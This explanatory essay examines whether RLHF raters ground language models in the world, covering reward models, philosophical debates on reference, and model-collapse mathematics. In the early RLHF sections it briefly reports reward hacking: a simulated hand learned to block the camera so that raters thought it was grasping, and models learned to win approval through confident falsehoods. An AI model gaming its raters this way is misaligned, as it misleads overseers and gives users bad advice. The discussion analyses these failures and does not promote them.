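# Whether human evaluation grounds language models or only extends the text loop

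## How people judge language models and what grounding means

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing. Developers then hire people to judge which of its answers are better, and train it further to produce more of what those people liked. People disagree about what this second stage adds. The judges have first-hand experience of things like pipes, prices and weather, so they may know things that the writing left out. But their opinions may also come from reading the same kind of text, in which case their judgements add little that was not already in the model's training text.

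### One comparison

A rater is a person who scores, ranks or compares a model's outputs, for training or for evaluation. Suppose a rater is comparing two answers a model has written to the question of whether epoxy putty will hold on a leaking joint in a hot-water pipe. Answer A says to clean the joint and press the putty on, and that this will fix the leak permanently. Answer B says the putty will last only a few weeks and recommends draining the pipe and resoldering the joint. The rater chooses B. Suppose also that B is right, and that putty on this joint will fail within the month. That fact is the ground truth, which is what makes an answer right or wrong regardless of what any judge believes.

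The rater may have preferred B because she once patched a pipe joint with putty herself and it leaked. She may have looked up the putty's temperature limit in the manufacturer's data sheet. She may never have soldered a pipe but have learned from home-repair forums to think of putty as a stopgap. Or she may know nothing about pipes and have chosen B because it sounded knowledgeable. In each case, the developer receives the same record, which shows only that she preferred B to A for this question. Some interfaces let raters add comments, but the usual training step uses only which answer won.

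In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write the recorded feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x is the output the human sees, and ε is random noise. All the differences between the woman with the wet floor and the woman who guessed are in H, but only y is recorded.

The x in that formula also matters. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which Krakovna and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because in the images this looked the same as reaching for it. Those raters could at least see a picture of the scene, while the rater of the putty answers has only two paragraphs of text and must rely on what she already knows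 about pipes or can find out.

If a rater judges only from what she has read, her rating is part of a text loop, a cycle in which models learn from text, produce text, and receive corrections that also rest only on text. The loop still has some connection with the world, since somebody at the factory presumably heated a sample before writing the data sheet, and some of the people on the forums had wet floors of their own. But that contact happened before the judging began, and the model may already have been trained on the record of it. A rater who has patched a joint can add an observation that nobody wrote down.

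### From the click to the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these clicks to train a model towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer. The prediction is needed because no workforce could read everything a model writes during training. The stages of RLHF are fairly standard, and Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers the method in detail.

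Training starts with pre-training, in which the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning on good examples of questions and replies, so that the model answers a question instead of continuing it.

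Next, the model writes two or more answers to the same question, and raters choose the one they prefer. They may also indicate how strongly they prefer it. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without ties in early work at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers still reduced each judgement to a winner and a loser before training. Lambert also points out that raters may prefer one answer to another when both are wrong.

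The developers next train a reward model, a second program that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, its estimate of how well raters would like that answer. To get from comparisons to numbers they use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

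Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is about 0.31 if that probability was 0.73, and about 1.31 if it was 0.27.

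The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and no particular score means "correct". It also has no term for why a rater chose an answer. Suppose a hundred raters compare the two putty answers. Ten have patched a joint like this one, and all ten choose B. The other ninety judge by how confident each answer sounds, and 72 of them choose A. A reward model that fits the 72 to 28 split exactly puts A ahead by ln(72/28), or about 0.94. Without the ten experienced raters, the lead would have been ln(72/18), or about 1.39. Their experience with leaks therefore affected the scores, but only by reducing the lead of A, the wrong answer. In practice, a pair may have a single rater, and the reward model mixes these two kinds of judgment across thousands of different questions.

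This illustrates a remark by Casper and colleagues that a reward model learns from human approval and has no ratings of what is truly desirable to learn from. They add that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this confidence can itself win approval. But if ninety of the raters were plumbers and ten were guessing, the same formula would make the score reflect the plumbers' experience, and the reward model might apply that experience to joints no rater was asked about.

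In the last stage the model writes answers to a large number of questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this tends to go wrong. The reward model is an imperfect guide, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Training hard against its scores can push the scores up while real quality falls, which is known as overoptimization. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes it as a deduction from the reward of each answer:

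adjusted reward = score − β × ln(probability now / probability under the starting model)

The developers choose β. If it is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses about 0.23 from its score. The average of the logarithm over the answers the model now gives is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, so engineers call the deduction a KL penalty. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model, which learned from text. The raters make some of the things the starting model could already write more likely and others less likely.

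The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in commercial systems as a continuing process in which developers keep revising the comparisons and the reward models. One reason is that comparisons become outdated when the model changes. Lambert reports that they work best when raters judge answers from the current model or a closely related one. Rating and retraining therefore form a cycle, and where that cycle leads is a separate question from how good any one comparison was.

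### Rating for training and rating for evaluation

People's choices between two answers can be used to evaluate language models as well as to train them. Visitors to Arena, a public website, compare answers from two models, and the site uses their votes to rank the models. The votes do not by themselves change the models. When a chat application asks a user which of two replies is better, the user generally cannot tell whether the choice will be used for evaluation or training.

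Evaluations can also ask raters to put correctness first. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) used raters with at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical field, who saw the task, two anonymous responses and the reference answer. They were told to consider fluency, length and politeness only when the responses were otherwise equal. They could declare a tie or use a separate label when both responses were bad or the item was impossible to judge. Two wrong answers would get that label, whereas a forced choice would make raters prefer one of them.

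A reference answer mostly shifts the burden of knowing what is correct from the rater to whoever wrote the answer. The rater compares one text with another, and the result is only as good as the writer's knowledge. Researchers call a judgement they treat as ground truth a gold label, though it can be wrong.

A mistaken rating in an evaluation gives developers a slightly false picture of their model. In training, the reward model generalises from the mistake to similar questions, so other people who ask them get bad advice too. Evaluation mistakes can still affect training a little, because developers look at evaluations when they decide what to train next.

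### Judges other than people

An automated judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. A developer gives it the question, the answers and usually instructions on what counts as good, and it returns a verdict in seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that such feedback scales but may carry over the judging model's biases. An automated judge has never patched a pipe, so unless its operators give it an instrument or a way to run a test, its verdict on the putty can rest only on text. Researchers often justify using these judges by comparing them with people. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports 96 comparisons by human raters, who called 39 of them equal. In the other 57, the raters agreed with the automated judge 41 times, or 72%, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 82%. This is decent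 evidence that the judge responds to something people also see in an answer, but weaker evidence that it gets facts right, because the same confident paragraph can mislead both a person and a program.

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a check computes, typically by running code or by comparing a final answer with a known one. If a program has to sort a list, a computer can run it on a thousand lists, and the output does not depend on anybody's opinion of the code. Lambert gives a simpler example, a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letters, but not whether the poem is good. The signal is only as good as the check. A program can pass every test its author thought of and still fail on the next list, and an answer key is a gold label that somebody supplied. No such check exists inside a computer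 for the putty, because somebody would have to apply it, turn on the hot water and wait.

### Three questions about grounding

People who ask whether raters "ground" a language model may mean different things by the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five kinds of grounding. Sensorimotor grounding links a word such as "putty" to the look and feel of putty, and relational grounding links it to other words, such as "sealant". In communicative grounding, two speakers settle between them what they mean by the word, and in epistemic grounding, a program might look it up in a store of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these four kinds tie one representation to another but leave open how any of them comes to be about putty itself. The fifth kind, referential grounding, is the relation by which a word or an internal state is about a particular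 thing in the world. Philosophers disagree about what establishes this relation.

Reference is a separate question from truth, though the two are easily confused. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, a representation must be able to misrepresent. If the words in Answer A refer to putty and pipes, the answer makes a false claim about them, but if they refer to nothing, it is neither true nor false until a human reader supplies a meaning. So a rater could help give the model's words their reference and still push the model towards falsehoods.

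Truth-tracking is the degree to which judgements or outputs change when the facts change. If the manufacturer reformulates the putty so that it lasts for decades, a rater who tries the new product will start to click A. A rater who goes by the sound of the answers will still click B, because nothing on her screen has changed. Both raters were right to click B before the change, so counting correct clicks on that question would not have told them apart. Truth-tracking does not settle the question of reference, since a philosopher who holds that the model's sentences mean nothing until somebody reads them can still follow answer B and keep the floor dry.

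A loop of judging and retraining may eventually settle on a fixed result. Mathematicians call the approach to such a result convergence, and its speed is a separate matter from where it ends. Suppose the developers repeat the cycle, each time with a crowd similar to the hundred raters who preferred A by 72 to 28. The model can settle firmly on the advice that putty is permanent, which is false, though quite possibly still about real pipes. A loop can also follow the truth without settling. If homeowners ask what copper pipe costs and the raters check the price each morning, the model's answer will keep changing for as long as the price does.

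All this assumes that there is a fact for the rater to get right. If the homeowner had asked for a limerick about the leak, there might be no ground truth about which of two limericks is funnier beyond the rater's own response. Her click would then be first-hand evidence, unlike most clicks about plumbing, because it would report her own reaction. It would still be an unreliable measurement. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two answers they would rather receive, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The researchers found the "slightly better" verdicts so unstable that they kept only the "much better" ones for testing models. Lambert argues more generally, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that preferences change during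 and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed.

Most real comparisons reflect both taste and fact. The rater may have preferred B partly because putty fails and partly because B was shorter. The reward model returns one number for the whole answer, so nobody can tell how much of it came from the fact about the pipe.

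## Philosophical arguments on whether a rater's judgement connects a model to the world

A rater might choose Answer B because they once patched a pipe with putty and watched it leak. Their choice then depends on something that happened to a real pipe, but it does not obviously follow that the word "putty" refers to putty when the model writes it. Philosophers were arguing about what connects symbols to things long before people rated chatbot answers, and much of the present dispute goes back to two thought experiments, one about a dictionary and the other about an octopus.

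### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The symbol grounding problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning of their own, beyond the meaning people read into them. The programs he had in mind combine symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes, which are arbitrary. A user may know that one symbol stands for apples, but this makes no difference to how the program runs. Harnad compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each entry leads only to more entries. An adult might still manage it, as scholars have with dead scripts, by guessing which patterns match things they know from a first language and from experience of the world, but someone with no first language would have nothing to match the patterns against.

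He proposed that a system learn to recognise some kinds of thing through its senses, name them, and get the rest of its words by combining those names. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the words "striped horse" without having seen a zebra.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, illustrate a similar worry about language models with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about the islands, but it is good at statistics, and after a while it can predict how each islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts replying to one of them in the other's place. It handles small talk well. When the islander invents a coconut catapult and asks what her friend thinks of it, the octopus has no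 idea what a coconut is, but it can send the sort of compliment her friend used to send, and she may well be satisfied. But when a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

The bear example is no longer a good test, since a current chatbot would have plenty of suggestions for fending off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller's main point still stands because it concerns the compliment, which made sense only because the islander read sense into it. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across, and conclude that a system cannot learn this relation from the expressions alone.

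In the octopus thought experiment, nobody rates the octopus's replies. Suppose the islander did, sending back one beep if the advice had worked and two if it had not. The octopus would learn to send more of the advice that works, and which advice works depends on coconuts and bears. Would its word "coconut" then be about coconuts? Coelho Mollo and Millière ask roughly the same question about models trained with human feedback, and they answer yes.

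### An argument from selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière posted their paper on the "vector grounding problem" in April 2023 and published the final version in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. The problem is named for the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that language models compute with, whereas Harnad's programs used symbols. In the 2023 abstract, they made the claim for certain models, particularly those trained with RLHF. In the 2026 abstract, they make it for large language models more broadly, but in a later Brains Blog post they still call fine-tuning their most straightforward argument.

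The argument relies on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends partly on its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood, because that is how earlier hearts kept animals alive. Similarly, certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges because evolution preserved them for signalling edges. When they fire at a drawing that merely suggests an edge, they misrepresent, because they have failed to perform that function. Smoke also carries information about fire, but it cannot misrepresent because it has no such function.

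Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An internal state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing through some causal route, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.
2. People who had dealings with the world wrote the training text, so the states a model learns from that text carry information about the world, by an indirect route.
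3. When raters reward factual accuracy, whether an answer succeeds depends on how things are.
4. Fine-tuning on those ratings keeps the states that help the model give accurate answers, and keeps them because of the information they carry.
5. Some internal states of a fine-tuned model therefore refer to things in the world.
6. Those states help to cause the model's answers, so some of its answers refer to things too.

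On this account, the text has already supplied the causal link to putty, so the rater's click does not need to add any new fact about pipes. It only has to make the difference between true and false matter in training. A rater who learned everything she knows about putty from repair forums could do that, provided the forums were right. Her click might then help the model's words refer to putty even though it adds no observation that the forums lacked.

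Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the step about fine-tuning with an idealised case in which judges rank answers only by which contains more truth and less falsehood. The developers then use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on these comparisons, without a separate reward model. Real raters also respond to tone and length, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their conclusion to subjects where the training stressed accuracy.

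*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) supports the same step. Pre-training favours probable continuations, so it discourages a nonsensical continuation only when it is also improbable. Raters, however, reject nonsensical answers because they are nonsensical. Whether past answers made sense is therefore one cause of what the trained model now tends to write, and teleosemantics requires this kind of history.

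One objection is that fine-tuning changes a model too little to determine whether it refers to things, since pre-training accounts for most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is has little to do with whether it refers to anything, because some very simple animals have states that represent things while a complex machine might have none.

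They draw a surprising conclusion from this. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a fully trained model, the copy would write the same answers as the original, but on their theory its states would refer to nothing, because nothing had selected them. Similarly, if pre-training alone happened to give a model the same weights as one that raters had also shaped, the first model would lack any reference that the raters had given the second. If this is right, examining a model's answers could never show whether raters had made its words refer.

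Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that predicting text is sometimes enough for a model's words to refer to the world, without any raters. Researchers trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello, only to predict legal moves and with no human ratings, and found that it had developed internal states that encode the position on the board. When they altered one of these states so that a piece changed sides, the predicted moves changed to fit. Othello has strict rules, however, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that the same holds for everything people write about a subject such as plumbing.

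### Harnad's reply and the example of uranium

In *Vector Grounding?*, a June 2023 blog post, Harnad (2023) responded to the early version, mainly to its abstract. He agrees that most words can get their meaning through other words. In earlier work on the structure of dictionaries, he and his colleagues found that a person who already understood about 1,000 words could learn all the others from definitions. Those 1,000 words must be learned some other way, or the whole dictionary would be circular. For "apple" to be directly grounded, a speaker must be able to recognise and handle apples, and a program that only exchanges text cannot do this for any word. Harnad thinks a robot might be able to, if it could learn to recognise and handle the things its basic words name.

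On this view, the rater with the wet floor cannot ground the word "putty" for the model, even though her experience grounds it for her. The model receives only her rating, which is another symbol and less informative than a dictionary entry.

The best reply appeals to testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and have heard about it from teachers and newspapers, but when they call it dangerous, they are still talking about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that being connected to uranium through a chain of other people, some of whom have handled it, is enough for a person's thought to be about it. They see a language model as one more link in such a chain.

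A correspondent had already put a version of this to Harnad, suggesting that language models know the world as blind people know colours, from what others tell them. Harnad answered that blind people have touched, heard and moved among things themselves, and that this grounds enough of their words for them to understand what sighted people describe. Similarly, someone who has never seen uranium can understand a description of it because they have picked up other metals and been burned by a stove. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case.

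How much this difference matters depends on the question being asked. The chain behind the model's "putty" ends with people who have handled putty. Harnad wants part of the chain to end inside the speaker, because he is asking what words mean *to* the system that uses them. Coelho Mollo and Millière are asking what the system's states are about, and they think this question can have an answer even if the system understands nothing. They also don't think the senses solve the problem by themselves, since we still need to explain why a stored image of an apple is about apples. If the explanation is a causal link together with a history of selection, the same combination might explain what a word is about.

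That is a good answer to the claim that sensory contact is what creates reference, but a weaker answer to the more modest claim that a system needs direct contact with something before it can use testimony to refer to other things. The uranium example cannot test the modest claim, because everyone who talks about uranium has had plenty of direct contact with other things.

### Borrowed contact with the world

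Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts much of the argument from selection, including that text bears traces of the world, that training is a real form of selection, and that raters apply standards such as factual accuracy. He objects that raters' verdicts, rather than the world itself, select the model. A frog whose eye cells fire at shadows goes hungry, so the world that the cells represent also decides whether the frog survives. A rater, by contrast, compares a paragraph with her beliefs and gives a verdict on it, which training turns into a number that makes similar paragraphs more or less likely. The rater has contact with the world, but the model is the system being selected, so it only borrows her connection.

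*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related objection. A person can judge the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" by the state of affairs it describes. On this account, a language model works only inside the quotation marks, with patterns in what people have written. One could add that a rater does go outside them when she checks an answer against an actual pipe, but the score she sends back does not give the model access to the pipe.

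Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly because they stop firing when it is taken away. Real fires are among the distant causes of a model's internal numbers, since people who had seen fires wrote about them, but putting out a fire changes nothing in the model. He imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars, where their own language soon adapts. "Outside" comes to mean a lethal vacuum, and "heavy" and "light" change meaning in the weaker gravity. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and Cojocariu writes that its associations would begin to shift only when the settlers' new writing entered its training data.

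Cojocariu's Mars example leaves out the raters. If the settlers compared the model's answers and the developers trained the model on their choices, the advice about fresh air would soon become rare, even if nobody wrote anything about Mars. The settlers' choices would depend on the vacuum outside, so the model's answers would change because the facts were different, which is what truth-tracking requires. Cojocariu could fairly reply that the settlers are still judging text and that the model has still had no contact with a vacuum. Even so, his example works much less well against a model that gets new feedback than against one that gets none.

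Coupling also seems too strong a condition on reference. A retired plumber who has not looked at a tube of putty for ten years may have beliefs about it that no longer respond to changes in the product. If the manufacturer has improved the formula, her beliefs are out of date, which is possible only if they are still about the putty. Cojocariu would presumably point to her earlier encounters with it, since he holds that grounding begins in an organism's own experience, before it has any language, and that words later attach to what that experience has built up. His objection then comes close to Harnad's requirement of some direct contact in the speaker's own past, and the arguments about uranium apply to it in the same way.

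The objection that a model's standards are borrowed is harder to answer. People also learn by other people's standards. When a child calls a wolf a dog and her father corrects her, she learns from his knowledge of wolves, and her word "wolf" still refers to wolves. Cojocariu himself notes that some versions of teleosemantics count learning as a form of selection. But the child will eventually encounter dogs herself, while the model's training may consist only of corrections. If all the model's standards come from raters, whether those standards connect it to the world depends heavily on whether the raters' verdicts respond to the facts.

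Cojocariu also argues that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of the traces that grounded speakers leave in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière are on the other side of the dispute, but their example of a randomly generated copy supports much the same conclusion. Experiments on raters and models can therefore provide evidence about whether answers follow the truth, but neither side could accept them as settling whether the answers refer to anything.

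### Whether meaning needs a speaker's intention

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) develops an objection close to Bender and Koller's. The same words can express many different things, and only the speaker's intentions settle which. "Joint", for example, can mean a pipe fitting or a piece of beef. A New Yorker who answers a question about getting from Jackson Heights to NYU believes that these names refer to a neighbourhood in Queens and a university, and she chooses her words to pass on something she believes. According to the paper, a language model has no such intentions. It is rewarded throughout training for predicting fragments of text, so any beliefs or intentions it did have would be about fragments of text. The paper holds that human feedback changes nothing important, because it only helps to decide which continuation counts as correct.

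Fine-tuning weakens that last step. In RLHF, the reward model scores complete answers and can give a high score to one that was improbable under the original text. If *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* is right that this kind of training gives a model a new task, then predicting the next fragment is no longer its only task. That would remove one reason for being sure that the model has no intentions, though it would not show that it has any.

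A more direct reply is that some representations need no intention behind them. Edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, for example, represent edges without any intention to communicate. If a model has states that represent pipe fittings in the same sense, and these states lead it to write "joint", then something in the model determines which kind of joint is in question. Someone who thinks meaning requires intention can accept this and still deny that the written sentence means anything, because saying something to someone may require more than an inner state with the right content.

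Another reply appeals to the meaning words have in a public language. A departure board that reads "Platform 3 closed" seems to mean that platform 3 is closed, although the board intends nothing. One can trace that meaning to the staff who set up the board, but nobody at an AI company composed the sentence about putty. Saul Kripke's account of names, from his 1970 lectures, looks more promising because it lets a name keep referring to the same person or thing as it passes from one speaker to the next. But it still depends on intention, since Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did.

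*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes an intermediate position. People credit one another with reference because they can use expressions, tell cases apart, accept corrections and return to the same topic later. They use perception, memory and a body to do these things, and they bear social responsibility as they do them. Human language preserves many of the resulting patterns, and training can turn these into stable structures inside a model that affect what it writes. On this view, if a model refers at all, its reference derives from human practice through language.

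Raters do not fit easily into the intention-based objection. The woman who clicks on B did not write it, and she may not be asserting it either, since she could be choosing the better of two bad answers. She intends to report a preference, which is not the intention that would give the sentence about resoldering its meaning, so those who think meaning needs a speaker cannot count her as the speaker.

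### Selection for truth or for approval

The argument from selection assumes that rewarding accuracy selects states for tracking the world. But raters can reward only what they believe to be accurate, or what they like for some other reason. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper also based on teleosemantics, concludes that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects their representations towards human beliefs.

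Suppose raters judge a hundred pairs of answers. In ninety they prefer the true answer, and in the other ten they share a false belief and prefer the false one. An internal state of the model that tracked the facts perfectly would match the raters' choice in ninety pairs, while one that tracked the raters' beliefs would match it in all hundred. Training on these ratings therefore favours the state that tracks belief, but only because of the ten pairs where the raters were wrong. If the raters had been right every time, their ratings would not distinguish the two states.

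A version of this problem arises in teleosemantics with the frog. Frogs strike at small dark moving things, including pellets flicked past them, which raises the question of whether their eye cells represent flies or only small dark moving things. A common answer is that the cells are for detecting food, because the frog's ancestors survived when enough of what they swallowed was food. On this view, the cells misrepresent pellets as food.

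The same question applies to a rating. If the rater had put putty on a joint like this one and seen it leak, the leak explains her belief and her belief explains her rating. Her belief is a step between the fact and the reward, but that does not by itself stop the model's states from being about the fact, just as the frog's retina does not stop the frog's cells from being about flies. If she instead went by the answer's confident tone, the tone explains her rating, and whether putty holds plays no part in the explanation.

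This makes it possible to separate error from the lack of any connection with truth. Suppose a group of plumbers all learned the same outdated temperature limit and therefore reward a wrong answer about one product, but their other ratings depend on how pipes behave. A state that training kept because of those other ratings could have the function of tracking whether a repair will last. It would misfire in this one case, which the theory allows for even if the mistake is systematic. Now suppose that all the raters judge answers by tone. Training may then keep a state that tracks how confident an answer sounds. When this state leads the model to recommend putty for a hot-water pipe, it has not misfired, because its function has nothing to do with pipes.

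The two cases differ in whether the ratings track the truth, so the premise about selection is partly empirical. It would be doubtful wherever raters reliably reward confident falsehoods, and philosophical argument alone cannot establish how often they do.

Raters also differ from the frog in a way that supports the sceptics. A frog that mistakes a pellet for a fly gets no food, so evolution selects against the error, but when a rater mistakes a falsehood for a truth, training reinforces the mistake. The homeowner's floor gets wet, but this has no effect on the model unless somebody reports it. Raters' beliefs can be corrected by other means, such as leaks of their own or data sheets, and to that extent the facts still influence training. The argument from selection seems sound for states that survive training because of raters whose beliefs are corrected in these ways. It does not extend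 to everything that fine-tuning shapes, and the ratings alone will not show which states it covers, because a click is recorded the same way in either case.

The sceptical conclusion is also limited, because people's beliefs about putty are part of the world. A model state that tracked those beliefs would still be about something, though not about putty. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models have contents that match no human concept, because training rewarded them for tracking features of the world that people do not pick out. For example, a model might represent the category of advice that a tired rater would mistake for a plumber's.

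Some systems avoid this difficulty because their training does not rely on anyone's judgement. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and the robot's own movements. Training preserves some of such a model's internal states because they help it choose actions that turn out as intended. David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed a broader shift towards rewards that come from the consequences of a system's actions. A robot that had to seal the joint and then turn on the hot water could still misread its sensors, but producing confident language would not be enough to complete the task.

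### What a sound argument would establish

If the argument from selection succeeds, some of a model's states and answers are about things in the world, regardless of who reads them. Answer A would then be a false claim about putty. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that an inaccurate model can have states that refer, as long as training kept those states for the information they carry. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that debates about reference leave the question of factuality largely open, because a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims. He would rather ask what a model commits itself to when it asserts something, and how it can be held to account.

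The argument also does not establish that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. This partly reduces their disagreement with Harnad, because he was asking for words that mean something to the machine.

Reference might not be necessary for the abilities people care about. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent about the world, and in some sense understand it, without having states directed at it. On that view, a model whose states tracked only what experienced plumbers believe would give very good advice about pipes as long as the plumbers were right.

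## Mathematical results on where training on judged output ends up

Repeated rating and retraining will change a model's answers, whether or not its words refer to real things such as pipes. Researchers have worked out where this process ends for models far simpler than a language model, and the end point depends heavily on what the judges know that the training text leaves out.

### How much a rating can add

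Let W stand for the facts about the world, T for the model's training text, and L for the labels, meaning the raters' recorded choices. Judging can add knowledge of the world only if

I(W; L | T) > 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, H(W | T) − H(W | T, L), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It measures how much learning the labels reduces uncertainty about the facts for someone who already knows the text. The quantity is standard in information theory, but applying it to raters like this is an informal framing that the papers on retraining do not use.

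If a rater learned all she knows about putty from repair forums that are in the training text, then, given that text, her choices depend only on what the forums contain and on accidents such as tiredness. Her labels therefore add zero bits of information about putty. She could add something if she had read a data sheet that isn't in the training text, or if she had first-hand experience, such as a leak of her own.

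Raters who add zero bits can still be useful, because the formula assumes a reader who can work out everything that follows from T, and no real model can. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices. A matrix determines its eigenvalues, so the right answer contains no information that the matrix lacks. The network's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of them, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%. A judge who could recognise the best candidate would have tripled the accuracy. Similarly, a rater who remembers a forum thread that the model was trained on but barely learned can help it give the right answer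 about a leaking joint.

The formula also does not account for whether training uses the labels correctly. A rater who understood pipes but always chose the worse answer would supply as much information as an honest expert, since anyone who knew her habit could reverse her choices. But ordinary training would treat the answers she chose as better, which would make the model worse.

Even a knowledgeable and honest rater conveys little with each click. Suppose she picks the better of two answers three times in four, and is equally likely to err whichever answer is better. Information theorists call this a binary symmetric channel, and it can carry at most 1 − H(0.25) bits per comparison:

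H(0.25) = −0.25 × log2(0.25) − 0.75 × log2(0.75) ≈ 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81

So one comparison carries at most about 0.19 bits. A million comparisons carry at most about 189,000 bits, or 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 4,000-word article in plain text. That is far less than a model's training text contains, but a few bits can matter a lot if, for example, they settle whether putty is safe on a hot-water pipe.

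The 25% is an assumption, and only experiments with known answers can show how often raters err. It also matters whether they err independently. If three such raters vote on the same pair and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. If the same confident paragraphs mislead all three, the majority is wrong 25% of the time, no better than a single rater.

### Retraining without a judge

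If nobody judges the outputs and no new data come in, each new model learns from text that depends on the world only through the original T. No round can add information about the world, and each may lose some. Researchers call this decline model collapse, though they have not agreed on a formal definition. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained repeatedly on unfiltered output drifted away from the original data and lost some of its variety.

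The simplest case is a model that learns a single average. It starts with 100 real measurements with a standard deviation of 1, so the expected squared error of its estimate is 1/100. It then generates 100 artificial measurements around that estimate, discards the real ones, and takes the average of the artificial ones as its new estimate. Each round adds another 1/100 to the expected squared error, because the new average differs randomly from the old estimate and no real data corrects the difference. After 50 rounds, the expected squared error is 0.51, and the typical error has grown from 0.1 to about 0.7. Generating rapidly increasing amounts of data from round to round can keep the expected squared error bounded, but cannot bring it below the initial 1/100.

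Rare answers can disappear. If one answer in a thousand mentions that leftover flux corrodes copper, there is a 37% chance that a sample of a thousand answers never mentions it. A model that copied the frequencies in such a sample would never mention the corrosion.

### How good a filter has to be

In this research, a verifier is any judge, human or machine, that decides which outputs the developers keep for retraining. Feng and colleagues asked how accurate it needs to be. In their model, a generator sorts examples into two classes and gets a fraction p of them wrong. The verifier keeps each correctly labelled example with probability φ and each wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. The developers then train a simple linear classifier on whatever remains. With unlimited data, this classifier matches the best possible one perfectly if

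p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets every case backwards if p is above that threshold. The reason is fairly simple. After filtering, the correct and incorrect labels are in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ, and the inequality holds exactly when the correct ones are in the majority. A verifier that keeps 75% of the correct labels and 25% of the wrong ones puts the threshold at 0.75, so it could rescue a generator that is wrong 70% of the time. Without any filtering the threshold is 0.5.

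The sudden jump from always right to always wrong depends on unlimited data and a very simple classifier. On the eigenvalue task, accuracy rose more gradually as the filter improved. A network trained on ten million unfiltered outputs did worse than the network that produced them, which was trained on only 200,000 real examples. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled.

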